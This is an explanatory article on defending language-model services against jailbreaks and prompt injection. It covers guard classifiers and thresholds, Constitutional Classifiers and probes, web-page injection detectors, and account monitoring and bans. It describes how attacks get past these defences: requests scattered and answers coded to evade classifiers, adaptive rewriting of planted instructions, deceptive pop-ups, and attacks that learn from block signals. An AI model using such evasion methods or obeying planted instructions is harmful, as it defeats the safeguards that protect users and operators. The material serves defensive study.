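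The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini was already more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence succeeded in 75% of scenarios, after a median of 58 queries. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it.

### Is a higher price a success?

Most of these methods make attacks harder but not impossible. How much that helps depends partly on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt is independent, an average of 11.0 attempts per success means a 9.1% chance each time, and an average of 22.6 means 4.4%. An attacker whose account is closed after five attempts then has a 38% chance of success in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. With 100 attempts, success is almost certain in both.

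Once one person finds a wording that works on a deterministic model, others can reuse it until the developer changes the model, and it may still work after that. When Zaremba and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded at other reasoning settings and tried them at the highest setting, 19% still worked.

Finally, the value of making an attack harder depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If it takes 26 minutes to get the ending of a novel out of the bookshop's assistant, most people would read the last page of the book instead. Ziegler and colleagues were concerned with systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, where an extra 13 minutes gives little protection. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs from encryption, which would take more computation to break than any current technology can supply.

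## What do learned classifiers and monitoring add?

Instead of retraining the language model, an operator can add a separate guard model to check prompts or answers, and monitor how people use the service over time. A guard model can recognise wordings that no blocklist contains, and monitoring can limit what an attacker does with wordings the guard model misses. Both produce false alarms, which can greatly outnumber correct alarms when attacks are rare.

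### Scores and thresholds

A blocklist entry either matches a prompt or doesn't, while a guard model scores the whole text, with a number such as the probability that the text is a request for something forbidden. The operator sets a threshold, and the service refuses anything that scores above it. The scores below are invented.

| Question to the bookshop's assistant | Asks for the ending? | Score |
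|---|---|---|
| "Does the heroine make it to the final chapter?" | Yes | 0.91 |
| "I already know how this story ends, so do you have the sequel?" | No | 0.68 |
| "Will I need tissues for the last page?" | Yes | 0.62 |
| "Do you have this novel in large print?" | No | 0.02 |

The question about the heroine scores highest, although it contains none of the words a blocklist would look for. With a threshold of 0.5, the shop refuses both requests for the ending but also refuses the customer who wants the sequel. With a threshold of 0.8, that customer gets an answer, but so does the one asking about tissues. No threshold gets all four questions right. A better guard model might, but with any given model the operator has to trade missed attacks against false positives.

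A guard model can itself be deterministic. If it scores a particular wording below the threshold, that wording will then get through every time.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard model catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the model would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

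If the service refuses every flagged request, it wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, which many operators would accept. Having staff spend a minute on each alarm instead would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

A second classifier can check the requests that the first one flags. If it also catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of the harmless requests it checks, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Classifiers with similar training are likely to misclassify the same requests, so the real gain is usually smaller.

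### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most extensive tests of guard models come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

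They used the examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score after each token, so the server can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples.

The aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly every question in a subject. Someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%.

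Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. It invited 405 people and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. To win, participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reported attempts succeeded on all ten, although some extracted harmful information. One appeared to succeed only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

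The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version designed to block requests about chemical weapons. In an automated test using kinds of attack left out of the classifiers' training, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions.

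These results are for two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

A year after *Constitutional Classifiers*, its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), described two kinds of attack that got past the older design. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. The older answer classifier received only the answer, which is the situation Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about codes covers.

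The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Obscuring an answer can also make it less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

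### Reading the model's internal state

An exchange classifier costs more to run because a fairly large model has to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

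p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Here the h's are the numbers in the internal state, the w's are the weights and b is the constant.

Suppose the bookshop's probe uses two numbers, one that rises when the assistant discusses the plot and one that rises when it discusses the last chapter. The weights are 1 and 3, and the constant is −4. An answer about the opening scene might produce the numbers 1 and 0.2, for a total of −2.4 and a probability of 8%. An answer about the final scene might produce 1 and 2, for a total of 3 and a probability of 95%. A real probe uses many thousands of numbers, and most have no such simple meaning.

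During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's harm scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole answer flagged. They also gave the most weight to the places where the scores were highest. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a separate classifier removed more errors than combining two separate classifiers.

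In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The server then combines the two scores. The next table compares this system with three other designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
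|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute than the older design. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the final system were as weak as the older design, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and questions changed.

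In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the final system refused 0.05% of requests and the older design refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The paper also contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that figure came from a different system and a different sample of traffic, so it makes the improvement look much larger. At ten million requests a day, a 0.05% rate would mean 5,000 refusals.

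Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likewise reports that none had been found. But experts outside the programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks of the design with two exchange classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needs to know only whether the system blocked each input.

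### When the attacker aims at the detector

The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated several text-based detectors. Detectors that use a model's internal state can fail in the same way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four of these along with their own detector, MTK. Their attacker had access to the weights of both the model and the detector, and searched for text that would produce a harmful answer without triggering the detector.

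The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with each detector set to flag roughly 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column covers harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Attacks aimed at the detector caught | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
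| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the four existing detectors caught none of the attacks aimed at them, while MTK caught 85%. Most of the existing detectors check the model's state at only one or a few layers, and an attacker can make those layers look normal. MTK compares the prompt with stored examples at every layer and looks for an unusual path through the network. These results are encouraging, but they come from MTK's developers, and other researchers may find better attacks on it.

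These results don't show how well Anthropic's probe would perform. The attacker in this test had a large advantage because it could read the weights, which a customer of a commercial service can't do. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag about 0.1% of a standard set of conversations. A detector that flags 5% of harmless prompts would raise 500,000 false alarms a day at the service with ten million daily requests.

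### Detectors for web pages

An assistant that browses the web needs a detector for instructions planted in pages. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages containing such instructions, most from real websites, and paired each with a copy without the instruction. They tested how well general-purpose models could pick out the pages with planted instructions, and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The test set had equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, so the catch rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rates for HTML pages.

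| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more attacks than Claude Opus 5.5 but flagged more than three times as many harmless pages. Both models were acting as detectors following a written instruction, so these figures don't measure the safeguards built into either product.

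BrowseSafe-Guard did better than both with fewer than a billion weights, but it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection also leaves out some hard-to-recognise attacks, because it includes a page only if three large models identified an instruction in it in at least four of their six votes.

Recognising an attack doesn't stop a model from obeying it. In about 74% of cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model had flagged the page in a separate test. A detector therefore has to be able to stop the assistant, so ordinary code should act on its alarm.

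Chen and colleagues also rewrote the planted instructions in response to each assistant's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original instructions succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. The rewritten ones succeeded on 31% with Claude Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% with five other models. These assistants had no separate detector, so these success rates aren't comparable with the detection rates in the table.

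An attack can also contain little for a detector to find. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed ordinary-looking pop-ups on web pages and concealed where their buttons led. An undefended assistant that worked from screenshots completed the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs. Most of the detectors barely changed that rate, even before the attacker adapted. One detector, SnapGuard, reduced it to 24.3%, but it rose to 78.3% after the attacker had up to ten tries at adjusting each page.

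Some filters repair the text instead of rejecting it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to delete planted instructions and pass on the rest. A false positive then removes a sentence rather than the whole page. Average attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%. But the tests used fixed types of attack and left out automated searches for attacks that get past the filter.

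### How long experts need

Determined experts usually find a way through, so it helps to measure how long they take. The UK government's 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The underlying report draws on two years of tests, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Every system the Institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

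In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But even within a single kind of system, getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about 5 hours.

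More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits improved resistance to companies' investment in safeguards. A company that invests in protecting one subject may leave others easy to attack.

Jailbreaks that are not universal also matter. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model. It described the jailbreak that had led the US government to intervene as a potential "narrow, non-universal" one.

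### Watching accounts instead of prompts

A guard model usually classifies one conversation at a time. Monitoring links attempts over time, so the operator can respond to a pattern even when no single request is conclusive. This can also reduce false alarms.

Suppose the ten million daily requests come from a million customers who send ten each, and staff investigate any account with at least three alarms in a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary customer has about a one in eight million chance of reaching three alarms, so staff would investigate an innocent customer about once every eight days. If the 100 harmful requests come from ten accounts, the guard model will almost certainly flag each of those accounts at least three times. Staff would then examine about ten accounts a day, nearly all of them guilty, instead of 10,000 alarms.

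In practice, though, false alarms are concentrated among certain customers. The guard model may flag 10% of the questions from a chemistry teacher who asks about chemicals every day. A customer like this has a 7% chance of three or more alarms in a day, so 1,000 of them would add about 70 investigations. Attackers can also stay under the three-alarm limit by sending two harmful requests from each of 50 accounts.

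Monitoring is better suited to automated searches. A program that learns from which inputs the system blocks must trigger many blocks, and these leave a record. The bounty programmes allowed hundreds of thousands of attempts, but a commercial service could close an account long before it made that many.

### Bans and fresh accounts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability 0.2. Each attempt has three possible results:

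- success, with probability 0.01
- failure and a ban, with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198
- failure without a ban, with probability 0.792, after which the attacker tries again

Only the success and the ban end the process, so the attacker succeeds before a ban with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 0.048, or about 4.8%.

Without bans, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance. With them, an account lasts fewer than five attempts on average.

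But the attacker may be able to open new accounts. With 50, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

The next table shows what happens if the operator detects failed attempts more often or limits the number of accounts.

| Chance of a ban after a failed attempt | 1 account | 3 accounts | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 14% | 91% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 63% |

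An attacker with 50 accounts is still more likely than not to succeed if the chance of a ban rises from 20% to 50%. Limiting the attacker to three accounts helps much more. The effectiveness of bans therefore depends on the checks that stop a banned person from returning. An email address is a weak check because anyone can create another. A payment card or identity document is harder to replace, but checking it costs money, reduces privacy and excludes some honest customers. Attackers may also buy or steal other people's accounts.

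The calculation treats attempts as independent, which is probably too favourable to the operator. An attacker with 50 accounts can use the results from one account to choose the wording for the next. On a deterministic model, a wording that worked before a ban will also work from a new account, unless the operator has changed the model or its filters.

Bans also make false alarms more harmful. If one in five of the 10,000 daily false alarms led to a ban, the operator would ban about 2,000 innocent customers a day. A sensible operator would require several alarms or a human review before banning anyone, although this gives real attackers more attempts.

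### Learning from new attacks

When an operator finds a successful attack through monitoring, they can retrain the guard model to recognise it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by generating many variations on a few observed jailbreaks and training a guard model on them. The attack success rate fell substantially, both for the types of jailbreak in the examples and for unfamiliar types. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

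The operator can also run the retrained guard model over old conversations to look for earlier uses of the same attack.

Retraining a detector to catch an attack can also make it flag more harmless content. In the tests with pop-ups, the researchers retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The attacker's success rate fell from 91.5% to zero for the assistant that used screenshots, and from 87.0% to zero for one that also read the page's code. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the first assistant and 76.7% for the second. The detector seems to have learned to distrust pop-ups in general. The researchers also measured the zero success rates on the original attack pages, so the results don't show what would happen if the attacker adapted again.

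### Downloaded models and single answers

Monitoring requires a server that the operator controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. They can leave out the guard model, have no account that could be suspended, and can try as many prompts as their computer can process. No one else sees the attempts. The developer can train refusals into the weights before releasing them, but can't force users to install later fixes. Davies reports that models with published weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

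Even on a monitored service, a ban comes after the attempt that caused it. Banning works well against someone who needs a long series of answers, such as help with every stage of a complicated project, because the operator can step in before the last one, but it does little against someone who needs only one answer. After a customer gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal who the murderer is, the shop can close the account and train its guard model on the question, but the customer already has the answer.
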